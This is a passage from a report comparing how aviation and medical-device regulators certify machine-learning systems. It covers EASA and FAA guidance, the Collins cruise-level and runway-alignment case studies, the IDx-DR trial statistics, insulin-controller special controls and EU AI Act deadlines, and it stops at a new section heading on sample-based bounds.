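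Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. The left arm runs down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, and the right arm runs back up through tests against the specification at each level. Learning assurance adds a second V for the model, which makes a W. In the SAE and EUROCAE committee's draft, developers first write requirements for the "machine learning constituent", meaning the model together with the processing of its inputs and outputs. They then specify and collect data, train the model and verify it against those requirements. Next, they convert the model into software or hardware for the aircraft and verify it again after integration to check that it still performs as well.

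EASA set out numbered objectives for these steps in a 2024 concept paper, which it describes as neither definitive nor detailed guidance. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain the main ones:

| Objective | What the applicant must do |
|---|---|
| DM-07, DM-08 | Define quality requirements for the data, such as completeness and correct labels, and verify that the data meet them |
| LM-02, LM-05 | Choose performance measures and validate the model on independent data that reflect operating conditions |
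| LM-03 | Identify the training software and hardware, and qualify them if the safety case relies on them |
| LM-04 | Give quantified bounds on generalisation |
| LM-06 | Document each conversion from the trained model to the installed one, and show that it did not degrade the model's behaviour |

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model may perform in service than on the developer's data. The simplest version uses test cases that played no part in training. Hoeffding's inequality gives 99% confidence that, for n independent test cases, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by no more than √(ln 100 / (2n)). For 10,000 cases this margin is 1.5 percentage points, so a network that got 1% of the tests wrong should get at most 2.5% of cases wrong in service. Developers can also calculate bounds from the training data, but these must allow for the model's flexibility and are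 often too loose to be useful for neural networks.

Either kind of bound holds only if the data are a random sample of what the aircraft will meet. No test score can establish that, so an inspector has to examine how the developer defined the operating conditions, known as the operational design domain, and collected the data. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) notes that EASA makes this domain central to learning assurance but gives developers no further guidance on how to define it. The paper proposes a method for doing so.

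According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only models trained offline by supervised learning, and none at DAL A or B. A manufacturer cannot avoid these limits by describing the network as a small part of a larger system, because the network must meet the full rigour of its assigned level.

These limits come from guidance, and binding rules are still some way off. In November 2025 EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, partly to meet the EU's AI Act. It covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work alongside them. It addresses supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for a later extension (Avionics and Testing Innovations, *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*). The public comment period closed in March 2026. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI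 in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments and planned a second proposal to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

In June 2026, EASA released a new version of its concept paper for comment (EASA, 2026). It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems built on explicit logic or stored knowledge) and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. Reinforcement learning is harder to audit this way because the policy produces its own examples during training, and they change as the policy changes, so there is no fixed set to inspect. An inspector would have to examine the simulator and the reward instead, and an error in either could affect every example. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts an existing method for building safety arguments to such policies, but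 demonstrates it on a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without a collision, a much simpler task than flying an airliner.

### The FAA's approach

The FAA has tried to learn from individual projects before writing general guidance. Its existing rules for aircraft equipment require an applicant to show that a system performs its intended function and that the designer has reduced the risk from failures to an acceptable level. In its roadmap, the FAA expects these rules to be adequate for frozen models, but it lacks an agreed way to show compliance. It therefore works case by case through issue papers, in which the agency and one applicant record how they will resolve a novel question. In the roadmap, the FAA also favours starting with functions whose failure would have minor effects and moving to more critical ones with experience.

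In meetings with industry, the FAA has also described six engineering characteristics of a trained model. It expects applicants to turn these into requirements for each system, then provide evidence that the deployed system meets them. The definitions below follow Bezzecchi and colleagues, and the examples use a hypothetical network that replaces a table of collision-avoidance advisories.

| Characteristic | What it measures | Example |
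|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the modelling data | The share of table states in which the network gives the table's advisory |
| Behaviour | The outputs inside the operational design domain, and the unintended ones outside it | The advice for an intruder that flies faster than the stated maximum |
| Expected error | The statistical error when the model makes predictions | The average error in the scores for states between the table's entries |
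| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | The probability that a score is within a stated distance of the correct one |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes | Whether the advice changes if the measured distance shifts by 100 feet |
| Data completeness | Whether the modelling data cover all valid inputs | Whether the training states include the full range of speeds |

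Five of the six items on the list describe the model itself, and an auditor could measure them without knowing who trained it or how. Only data completeness requires access to the developer's records. The list also requires the applicant to state how much error the model will have, because some error is expected, whereas software is usually viewed as either correct or incorrect.

### Recommended Cruise Level

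The best-documented success of this approach is Recommended Cruise Level, a pilot's aid from the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace that suggests the best altitude to fly at. A conventional algorithm can calculate this, but it needs a lot of computing power, so Collins replaced it with a compact neural network. Collins chose the function as a low-risk trial. It only makes recommendations, which the pilot can decide not to follow, and it is classified as DAL D.

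Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe how the company reached agreement with the FAA. Collins first sent the FAA a white paper describing the network's design and intended use, including its operational design domain. The white paper also explained where the training data came from, how engineers prepared them, and which tools and settings they used in training, and it gave test results to show that the trained network met its accuracy and reliability requirements. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing regulations and recorded the method in an approved issue paper, SP06883WI-Q. The issue paper applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment. The FAA did not relax its requirements on the grounds that the network was only one component of a larger piece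 of software.

The case shows that a learned model can get through the existing process. But it was an unusually easy case, partly because the old algorithm provides a reference. Collins could in principle run that algorithm on any number of flight conditions and compare its answers with the network's. Most errors would also only waste some fuel or time. Bezzecchi and colleagues give no figures for the network's size or accuracy, so an outsider cannot judge how closely the network follows the original.

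The low assurance level also meant that Collins did not have to supply most of the evidence that a network makes impossible. At DAL D, DO-178C does not require low-level requirements, links from them to source code, or structural coverage. At DAL C all three become objectives, and a manufacturer would need some substitute for them. The approval of Recommended Cruise Level probably gives manufacturers little guidance on what to use.

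### Arguing for a catastrophic-level function

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), an FAA-sponsored study by a team from GE Aerospace and GE Vernova, tries to work out what an applicant would have to argue at DAL A, the most stringent level. It considers a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the centre of the runway after touchdown. The team assigned the system DAL A because steering off the runway could be catastrophic. Nobody has proposed to certify the system, and the study states that it is not FAA policy.

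The imagined aircraft has cameras on its nose and both wings. Each camera feeds a separate unit that contains an input filter and a neural network. The filter rejects pictures unlike those in the training data, and the network uses the rest to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its nose and the runway. A flight management computer combines the three sets of estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot.

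Paul and colleagues used an existing research network trained on simulated pictures of one runway at Grant County International Airport in Washington State. Its creators had taken one picture a second from a virtual camera on the right wing of a small Cessna. To keep the network simple enough for formal analysis, they cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converted each picture to greyscale and reduced it to 8 by 16 pixels. The network has 128 inputs, three hidden layers of 16, 8 and 8 nodes, and two outputs. The training set held 179,327 pictures and the test set 26,396, split almost equally among morning, afternoon, night and overcast conditions.

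| Training pictures | Error in the morning | Error in the afternoon | Error when overcast | Error at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning only | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Night only | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four conditions | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

A network trained only on morning pictures failed badly at night. The network trained on all the pictures, which the study adopted, did much better, but its error at night was still four to six times its error in other conditions. These figures combine squared errors in distance and in angle, so they do not give the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres. A requirement for a DAL A system would have to limit that distance.

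Since DO-178C cannot be applied directly, Paul and colleagues used the Overarching Properties, three general conditions that the FAA and NASA are exploring as an alternative route to approval:

- **Intent:** the behaviour that the developers defined is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour that people want.
- **Correctness:** the implementation does what the developers defined, under foreseeable operating conditions.
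- **Innocuity:** any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact.

For each property, the study states a claim and the premises an applicant would have to support with evidence. The argument for intent covers training data as well as requirements, because the data take the place of low-level requirements. The requirements must be correct, complete and verifiable, the data must suit the foreseeable operating conditions, and nobody may use the network outside the behaviour its users wanted.

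The argument for correctness covers training and verification. Developers must use one set of data to build the network and a logically independent set to qualify it. Otherwise, they might tune the network to the cases that will decide whether it passes. They must also test the network after training and again on the computer that will run it, or a suitable stand-in.

The FAA roadmap calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI. An inspector of ordinary code can use traceability and coverage to find parts that aren't needed to meet any requirement, but a network has no such parts. Paul and colleagues therefore have engineers list every way the network could contribute to an unacceptable outcome, then write a requirement to deal with each one. The list includes errors that are normal for a network, because even a good network will sometimes give a wrong answer for a valid image it has never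 seen.

One of the listed failures is that ordinary noise or distortion in a picture could cause wrong estimates. To address this, the study requires the training data to include all known non-adversarial variations that can affect the output. Another listed failure is a wrong estimate from a normal picture. The unit that contains the network cannot recognise such an error, so the study places a requirement on the flight management computer instead. The design has three cameras so that this computer can compare their estimates, and it must announce a failure if all three sets disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

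The study concludes from this that no part of the network can cause unacceptable harm. That follows only if the engineers' list is complete, and the study concedes in a footnote that completeness is hard to prove for systems in real environments. The requirement for disagreement also seems weak. Three networks with the same training would probably make similar mistakes, especially at night, and the computer would announce nothing if all three agreed on a wrong position, or if two did and the third was right.

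The example requirements are incomplete in other ways. Those that define the network's task cover the angle but not the distance from the centreline, and specify no error tolerance. Paul and colleagues present the requirements as illustrations. Their main contribution is a list of what an applicant would have to show, but they don't supply evidence that the premises hold. They also leave open how to test whether a dataset is representative, how to define the unfamiliar pictures that the filter should reject, and how to calculate a failure probability for a network as engineers do for a sensor.

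### The draft standard

The SAE and EUROCAE committee has spent several years turning its statement of concerns into a standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It would sit between the existing standards for aircraft systems and those for software and hardware, without replacing either. The committee expects the first issue to cover only supervised models that do not change in service, at DAL C or below. The first issue excludes information security and human factors.

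A first SAE ballot on the standard ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. It missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft in late October 2026, with a new target of 31 December. The page also lists a study, due in mid-2027, of what the standard would need for reinforcement learning. Manufacturers therefore have only drafts to follow for supervised models, and no industry standard for policies trained by reinforcement learning.

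### Process evidence and product evidence

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft emphasises the development process over evaluation of the model that will fly. The FAA offers the six characteristics as an alternative. The concern is partly justified, because a good process does not guarantee a good network. Two training runs with the same data and settings but different random starting weights will usually produce different networks. Their development records would be almost identical, yet one network might fail in a situation that the other handles.

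In the runway study, for example, night pictures made up a quarter of the training data, so an inspector who checked the balance of the dataset would have found nothing wrong. Only measurements of the finished network revealed how much worse it performed at night.

In its slides, the committee defends the draft as a cautious way to introduce a new technology. The standard would scale its objectives to the effect of a failure and set requirements for performance as well as for data and process. It would also limit which learning methods could be used and how critical the function could be, to guard against risks that nobody yet understands. EASA (2026) gave a more fundamental reason in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, arguing that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it".

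A network's frozen weights determine its answers, whatever its history, but an auditor needs that history to judge what a test result shows. The pictures in the runway study all came from one simulated runway, so even an excellent score would reveal little about how the network would perform in snow in Oslo. The score alone would not show the auditor where the test pictures came from, or whether the developer had trained the network on some of them.

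EASA's treatment of software tools suggests that records matter most when an auditor cannot check all of a network's outputs. According to the same conference paper, a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. A training program is also a tool, and its output is the network. If an auditor could check every answer a network might give, how the developer trained it would hardly matter. The auditor comes closest to this with a network that replaces an algorithm or a table, because there is a reference for the right answers and a few numbers can describe the inputs. For a camera-based network, the auditor can check only a tiny fraction of possible pictures and has to rely on records to judge whether that fraction was a fair choice.

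In practice the two regulators are closer than their dispute suggests. EASA's objectives include tests on independent data, and the FAA wanted to know how Collins had trained its network. They disagree mostly about which evidence should decide when the records are in order but the measurements are poor, or the reverse. The disagreement could still be expensive, because a manufacturer selling in both Europe and the United States might have to prepare two sets of evidence. The committee has not agreed on even initial guidance for functions at DAL A or B. In 2024 the FAA estimated in its roadmap that methods acceptable to both sides might be possible for highly critical systems in three to five years.

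## Medical device regulation and evidence of performance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, relies much more on measurements of the finished product than aviation authorities do. By June 2026 it had authorised about 1,450 devices that use AI, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Each device has an intended use, which states what it is for and which patients it suits. If the evidence shows that a device works well enough for its intended use, the FDA can authorise it even though nobody can trace its individual decisions to lines of code.

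### Routes to the market

The FDA sorts devices by risk into class I (low), class II (moderate) and class III (high). General controls, such as registration and reporting of harm to patients, apply to all three. The review before sale depends on the class and on whether a similar device already exists.

| Route | Typical case | What the manufacturer must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) notification | Moderate risk, with a similar device lawfully on sale | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the existing one |
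| De Novo request | Low or moderate risk, with no similar device | Controls for this type of device can give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective |
| Premarket approval (PMA) | High risk | The device itself is safe and effective, with clinical evidence |

By law, a new type of device starts in class III however small its risk, as the FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) explains. A De Novo decision moves it to class I or II. For class II, the FDA writes special controls, which are requirements specific to that type of device. Manufacturers of later devices of the same type can take the 510(k) route and name the earlier device as their "predicate", but they must meet the same special controls.

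To be substantially equivalent, a device must have the same intended use as its predicate. Its technology may differ if it raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness and the manufacturer shows that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. In principle, a learned device can therefore be equivalent to one with hand-written logic. Most AI-enabled devices took the 510(k) route. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, the technology behind language-model agents.

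### Software records and IEC 62304

The nearest medical counterpart to DO-178C is IEC 62304, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It covers the life cycle of medical software, from planning and requirements through testing to maintenance. Its safety classes run from A, the least severe, to C, the reverse of the order in aviation's assurance levels. A failure of class A software cannot injure anyone, a class B failure could cause a minor injury, and a class C failure could kill or seriously injure someone. Class C software needs a detailed design for each unit of code.

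IEC 62304 requires traceability between system requirements, software requirements, tests and risk control measures. It does not set a target for structural coverage. A manufacturer can therefore link the requirement "detect the disease" to a test of the whole network without explaining what any weight contributes.

The FDA recognises the standard, and manufacturers often cite it. The FDA's decision summary for IDx-DR, a system that detects eye disease in people with diabetes, lists ten kinds of software document, including a hazard analysis, requirements, design specifications, traceability and known faults (reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*). Parts of the system are conventional programs that send pictures to a server and return results. Developers can implement a requirement for these parts, such as a minimum picture size of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, in a line of code and test it. The main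 evidence for the diagnosis itself was a clinical trial.

The FDA's special controls for this type of device reflect that division. They require a full description of the algorithm, an analysis of hazards, and clinical measurements with confidence intervals. The manufacturer must also measure how results vary with the operator and the camera. The controls do not require the manufacturer to link an individual diagnosis to code or to a clinical rule. Innolitics also has a record of a similar device, which Aeye Health brought to market through a 510(k) in 2022. That record lists IEC 62304 among the standards used.

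### The IDx-DR trial

Diabetic retinopathy damages the blood vessels of the retina and is the main cause of blindness among working-age adults in the United States. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as doctors recommend. IDx-DR analyses retinal photographs taken in a family doctor's office and reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy. If so, the doctor refers the patient to an eye specialist. No clinician has to check the photographs. In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine.

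*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the study behind that decision. The manufacturer, IDx, paid for the trial, and several of the paper's authors had ties to the company. To prevent interference, an independent contractor locked the system before the trial and kept IDx from accessing the system or the results until the trial ended.

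Between January and July 2017 the researchers enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. The operators were existing staff who had never photographed an eye, and they received four hours of training. They took two pictures of each eye. If the system rejected the pictures three times, they gave the patient drops to widen the pupils and tried up to three more times.

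During the same visit, a certified photographer used a different camera to take three-dimensional pictures covering more than twice as much of the retina, along with a scan of its thickness. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs without knowing IDx-DR's results, and the majority grade served as the reference diagnosis.

The trial had two main measures. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the system clears. The researchers fixed the thresholds in advance with advice from the FDA:

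| | Level the trial had to rule out | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | below 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | below 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

To succeed, the trial had to rule out both low levels, each with a 2.5% chance of error. Abràmoff and colleagues report that the system exceeded the targets, and the estimates did exceed them. But the confidence interval for sensitivity starts at 81.8%, so the trial provides strong evidence that true sensitivity is above 75% and much weaker evidence that it is above 85%.

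These results come from a statistical model. Partway through the trial, the researchers had begun to recruit people with high blood sugar to find enough cases of the disease, and the model corrects specificity for this. The raw counts cover the 819 participants with both a reference grade and an answer from IDx-DR:

| | More than mild retinopathy | Mild or none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR flagged it | 173 | 65 | 238 |
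| IDx-DR did not | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

Another 40 participants completed the procedures but had no full reference grade. If IDx-DR had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7% (interval 76.7% to 84.2%), and the trial would still have succeeded. The system rejected the pictures of a further 33 participants, ten of whom had the disease. Counting those ten as missed would lower raw sensitivity from 87.4% to 83.2%, but doctors are instructed to retest or refer such patients.

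The 25 errors were mostly in milder cases. IDx-DR flagged everyone whose retinopathy reached a higher grade on the reference scale, including all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form. Its sensitivity of 87% also compares well with that of ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly. In earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, ophthalmologists found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, judged by the same scale.

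The system's sensitivity was 87%, whereas an almost identical version had reached 97% on a laboratory dataset. The researchers attribute the drop to better reference pictures, inexperienced operators and a less selective choice of patients. An auditor with only the laboratory result would have expected the system to miss 3% of cases, but it missed 13%.

### What a pass establishes

The trial supports the claim that IDx-DR finds roughly seven in eight cases among people like the participants, examined in the same way. For an individual patient, it gives only a probability. Of the 581 people the system cleared, 95.7% had no more than mild disease, and of the 238 it flagged, 72.7% had more than mild disease. These percentages depend on how common more than mild disease is, and it affected about 24% of the participants. In a clinic where it affected 10%, with the same sensitivity and specificity,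 a result clearing a patient would be right 98.5% of the time, but a flag would be right only 48% of the time.

The FDA reasoned that because retinopathy progresses slowly, later screenings would give doctors further chances to catch a missed case. A second test would cut the share of missed cases from 12.6% to 1.6% if errors were independent from one test to the next, but they probably aren't. In a separate study, operators photographed 24 people ten times each, and IDx-DR gave the same result every time for 23 of them. Such consistency is desirable in a measuring instrument, but it means that a patient whose disease is missed once will probably be missed again until the disease becomes easier to see.

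A pass also does not establish that the system obeys a particular clinical rule, such as "refer every patient whose retina is growing abnormal new blood vessels" (the sign of proliferative retinopathy). The system got all 16 such cases right, but a system that missed 17% of them would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting all 16 right. It is also impossible to write the rule's precondition in terms of pixels.

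IDx-DR is somewhat easier to inspect than a network that goes straight from image to diagnosis. It has separate detectors for signs of diabetic retinopathy, such as small haemorrhages, and an algorithm that combines their outputs. An auditor could test whether the haemorrhage detector responds to haemorrhages. But developers trained the combining algorithm and most of the detectors on data, so these contain no written rule for referral.

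Small groups pose a similar problem. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of race on accuracy, but only 12 of the 819 participants were Asian. At the average disease rate, about three of them would have been affected, too few to reveal even a large difference.

Results from other settings show that measured performance depends heavily on the conditions of use and the reference standard. In *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, IDx-DR could not analyse the pictures of 438 out of 1,716 patients (25.5%), compared with 4% in the trial. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a test on patients in the Hoorn Diabetes Care System in which the same set of answers from the device gave a sensitivity of 91% under one grading scale and 68% under another.

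### Rules for insulin dosing

Some special controls are closer to rules about behaviour. Many people with diabetes wear a sensor that measures glucose every few minutes and a pump that delivers insulin. A controller uses the sensor's readings to set the pump's dose. Too little insulin is harmful over time, while too much can cause unconsciousness or death within hours.

The FDA created a device class for controllers that automate insulin dosing in December 2019, when it authorised Control-IQ from Tandem Diabetes Care. The class covers any device that automatically calculates doses from glucose and similar inputs and sends them to a pump, so it would include a learned controller. An approved product need not use one. For example, Innolitics lists nothing under AI for the Omnipod 5 algorithm, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. The table shows how a manufacturer might try to meet the main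 regulatory controls with a neural network.

| Special control | Possible evidence for a learned controller |
|---|---|
| Clinical data that represent the intended users and situations | A trial of the frozen network that records glucose levels and dangerous lows |
| Safe therapy when communication fails or resumes | Conventional code that switches to a preset dose, with tests that cut the connection |
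| Safe operation when data fall outside the specified bounds | A range check before the network |
| Traceability showing that the design controls every hazard and that the manufacturer has validated every control | A link from "overdose", for example, to a dose limit and its test |
| A stored record of commands, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections | Ordinary logging code |
| Glucose readings only from authorised types of sensor, and commands only to authorised types of pump | A check when the devices connect |

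Conventional software around the network could satisfy most of these requirements. Even the traceability requirement only involves linking hazards to protective measures, not tracing how each dose is calculated.

Range checks and dose limits give only partial protection, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a sensor can report between 40 and 400 milligrams of glucose per decilitre, and that one unit of insulin lowers this patient's level by 50. The range check would reject a reading of 900 from a corrupted message, but it would accept a sensor reading of 300 when the true level is 100. A network that has learned to aim for 110 would then order 3.8 units, which could kill the patient. A limit of one unit an hour would reduce the immediate danger, but that single unit would still lower the patient's level to about 50, which is low enough to need treatment, and the network could order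 another unit in the next hour.

A hand-written controller could make the same mistake, but an inspector could use its formula to calculate the dose it would give for any false reading. The dose limit is a formal property that anyone can check, but it does not ensure safe treatment. To assess safety, the FDA relies on clinical data. The regulation sets no maximum rate of dangerously low blood sugar. It requires performance that is "appropriate, as determined by FDA", and lets the agency demand more data after release to look for rare harms. When the FDA authorised Control-IQ, it warned that the system could still calculate doses incorrectly or deliver them late, according to Health Data Management's *FDA clears interoperable automated glycemic controller*.

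A manufacturer could also try to show that its network is equivalent to Control-IQ. Innolitics describes a later controller that used Control-IQ as its predicate, and whose clinical study mainly aimed to show that it was not inferior. With a network, the FDA would first have to decide whether learning raises different questions of safety. If it does, the manufacturer cannot use the 510(k) route, however good the clinical results are.

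### Planned changes

Regulators have traditionally reviewed devices on the assumption that they will stay largely the same after release, and a significant change can require a new submission. IDx-DR's authorisation included a protocol for deciding which changes were large enough to need one, and version 2.3 received its own 510(k) clearance in June 2022 (Innolitics, *IDx-DR v2.3*). Later that year, Congress allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a set of future changes that the FDA authorises in advance.

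The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, set out the three parts of a plan:

- The description of modifications lists specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. It states whether updates will be automatic or manual, and whether they will apply everywhere or only at certain sites.
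- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against set criteria and release it. It also covers monitoring and when to return to the previous version.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, including the risk of bias.

One of the guidance's examples is a patient monitor that its manufacturer wants to retrain to reduce false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the current model catches 95% of dangerous events and gives ten false alarms per patient per day. The plan permits retraining on data from new hospitals if the retrained model catches at least 94% of events in a separate test set, gives fewer false alarms and performs no worse in any listed age group. A retrained model that catches 95% of events with six false alarms, and no decline in any age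 group, can go into use without a new submission. A model that catches 92% with two false alarms misses the 94% minimum, so it can't go into use this way even if some hospitals would prefer it.

The guidance excludes a new predictive claim for the same monitor. If the manufacturer wanted the monitor to forecast which patients would deteriorate in the next six hours, it would have to file a new submission, no matter how accurate the forecasts were, because forecasting would be a new purpose for the device.

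A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) controls measured performance, but not individual decisions. If the test set contains 1,000 dangerous events, the old model and an updated model that meets every criterion in the plan might each miss 50, but not necessarily the same 50. A patient whom the old model would have protected could therefore be harmed after the update. The plan can also permit automatic changes at a single site, so two hospitals might use different networks under the same product name. An auditor would need version records to know which network made a given decision.

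### How much evidence equivalence requires

Critics object that the 510(k) route compares a device with its predicate instead of requiring new proof that the device works, so a device may be cleared with little clinical evidence. Small losses in performance could also accumulate. If each of five successive devices were two percentage points less sensitive than the one before, the last would be ten points less sensitive than the original.

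The FDA states in its classification orders that special controls, together with general controls, provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. This claim is convincing for retinopathy software and insulin controllers, because the special controls for both classes also require clinical data from later manufacturers. It is less convincing for any class whose controls lack this requirement.

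The Congressional Research Service reports that stakeholders also disagree about the FDA's legal powers. Some want new ones, especially to monitor devices after release, while others consider the existing ones adequate. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the FDA identify the legal changes it needs to oversee AI devices. Supporters of the present system point to its flexibility, including an option to exempt some class II devices from the 510(k) process. The FDA has considered such exemptions for several types of AI radiology device.

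The FDA's guidance has become less complete. In January 2025 it published a draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, on what manufacturers should submit and how they should manage a model over its lifetime. In the draft, according to Scott, Prebula and Kontos in *AI as health care*, the FDA asks developers to describe the model's architecture, validate it across representative populations, address bias and watch for declining performance. The document was probably still a draft in June 2026, because the Congressional Research Service's survey of that month mentions final guidance on change plans but no final version of this document. The FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software in January 2026, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026).

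In the same month, the FDA issued a new policy on software that advises clinicians, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). By law, such software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) summarises. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, support a health professional's decisions, and let that professional review the basis for each recommendation independently instead of relying mainly on the software.

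The FDA's new policy relaxes two earlier restrictions. Software that gives a single recommendation can now qualify, and the FDA will not enforce device rules against some programs that calculate risk scores, such as those for heart attack. The agency remains concerned about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's advice too readily, especially in urgent decisions. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA issued the policy without asking for public comment and that the policy never mentions AI.

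The review condition is the closest US device law comes to requiring readable reasons. A program that applies a published guideline can show the clinician which criteria the patient met, so it may avoid FDA review entirely. A learned policy that cannot give a reviewable basis fails the condition and counts as a device. It must then go through FDA review, where it can be authorised on measured performance. Exempting software because it shows its reasons makes sense only if clinicians check them.

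### Devices under two European laws

In the European Union, manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices must follow device law and will soon have to follow the AI Act as well. Under the Medical Devices Regulation, independent organisations called notified bodies assess all but the lowest-risk devices. The AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a device that needs this assessment, or a safety component of one. That includes most AI-enabled devices, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* gives the system's European class as IIa, which requires a notified body, so IDx-DR is high-risk under the Act.

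The AI Act adds requirements on data quality, logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for guidelines on avoiding duplicate requirements |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring |
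| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, including medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A device already on the market before the date the rules start to apply to it has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, except for systems for public authorities. This gives manufacturers a reason not to change old models, even when retraining would improve them.

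The medical device industry had wanted a single set of rules. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains that machinery manufacturers got one. Most of the AI Act's high-risk provisions no longer apply to them directly, and the European Commission will write equivalent ones into machinery law. Medical devices remain under both the AI Act and device law, though the Commission can switch off an AI Act requirement where device law already gives equal protection. For aviation, lawmakers need only take the AI Act's requirements "into account" when they write rules for AI safety components.

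The arrangement may change before 2028, because a proposed revision of device law would limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices. Several national governments support this part of the proposal, according to the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), and the European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027.

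### Comparison with avionics

| | Avionics | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Links from requirements to code and tests, and coverage of the code | Performance in patients, with records of software development and risk control |
| Tolerated error | Less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours | Set for each device; IDx-DR missed one case in eight |
| Remaining risk | Falls on passengers and crew | Falls on the patient, who also stands to benefit |
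| Changes to a learned model | The applicant repeats the assurance process for each version | A PCCP can cover listed changes in advance |

The two error rates measure failures of different severity. A missed case of early retinopathy usually leaves time for treatment, but a catastrophic failure in flight can kill everyone aboard. The FDA also compares a device with the care patients would otherwise receive, whereas aviation authorities set the limit on catastrophic failures without considering how many lives the equipment might save. Many people who use IDx-DR would have had no eye examination that year, so a system that misses one case in eight can still prevent blindness.

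Insulin controllers are a closer comparison with aviation, because a wrong dose can kill. The FDA nevertheless places them in class II and will accept clinical data as the main evidence that doses are safe, whereas EASA does not intend to accept learned models at DAL A or B at first. The difference is partly practical. A trial can observe hundreds of patients through thousands of doses and detect common problems, but no feasible test could confirm that a system meets aviation's safety target. Clinical trials also miss very rare dosing errors, so the FDA can require data collection after release.

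Warnings and instructions pass part of the remaining risk to doctors and patients. IDx-DR's label, for example, tells doctors to urge patients with a negative result to test again later. Its manufacturer has also accepted contractual liability in place of clinicians, which changes who pays for a missed diagnosis but does not prevent the patient's loss of sight. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement exceptional.

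Medical device regulators are more permissive about changes to a model than aviation regulators are. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) can cover a device that updates itself automatically, while aviation authorities are still working out how to approve models whose weights stay fixed. The FDA can allow this partly because manufacturers can check many devices' results against later diagnoses. A collision-avoidance network provides little such feedback, because dangerous encounters are rare and nobody can observe what would have happened under different advice.

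## Testing behaviour and what samples can show

An auditor can test a learned policy without being able to read it. The auditor runs the policy on a set of situations, checks each decision against a formal property and counts the violations. A good policy may pass thousands of tests without a violation, and the auditor then has to estimate how often it could still violate the property in use.

### The bound from a clean run

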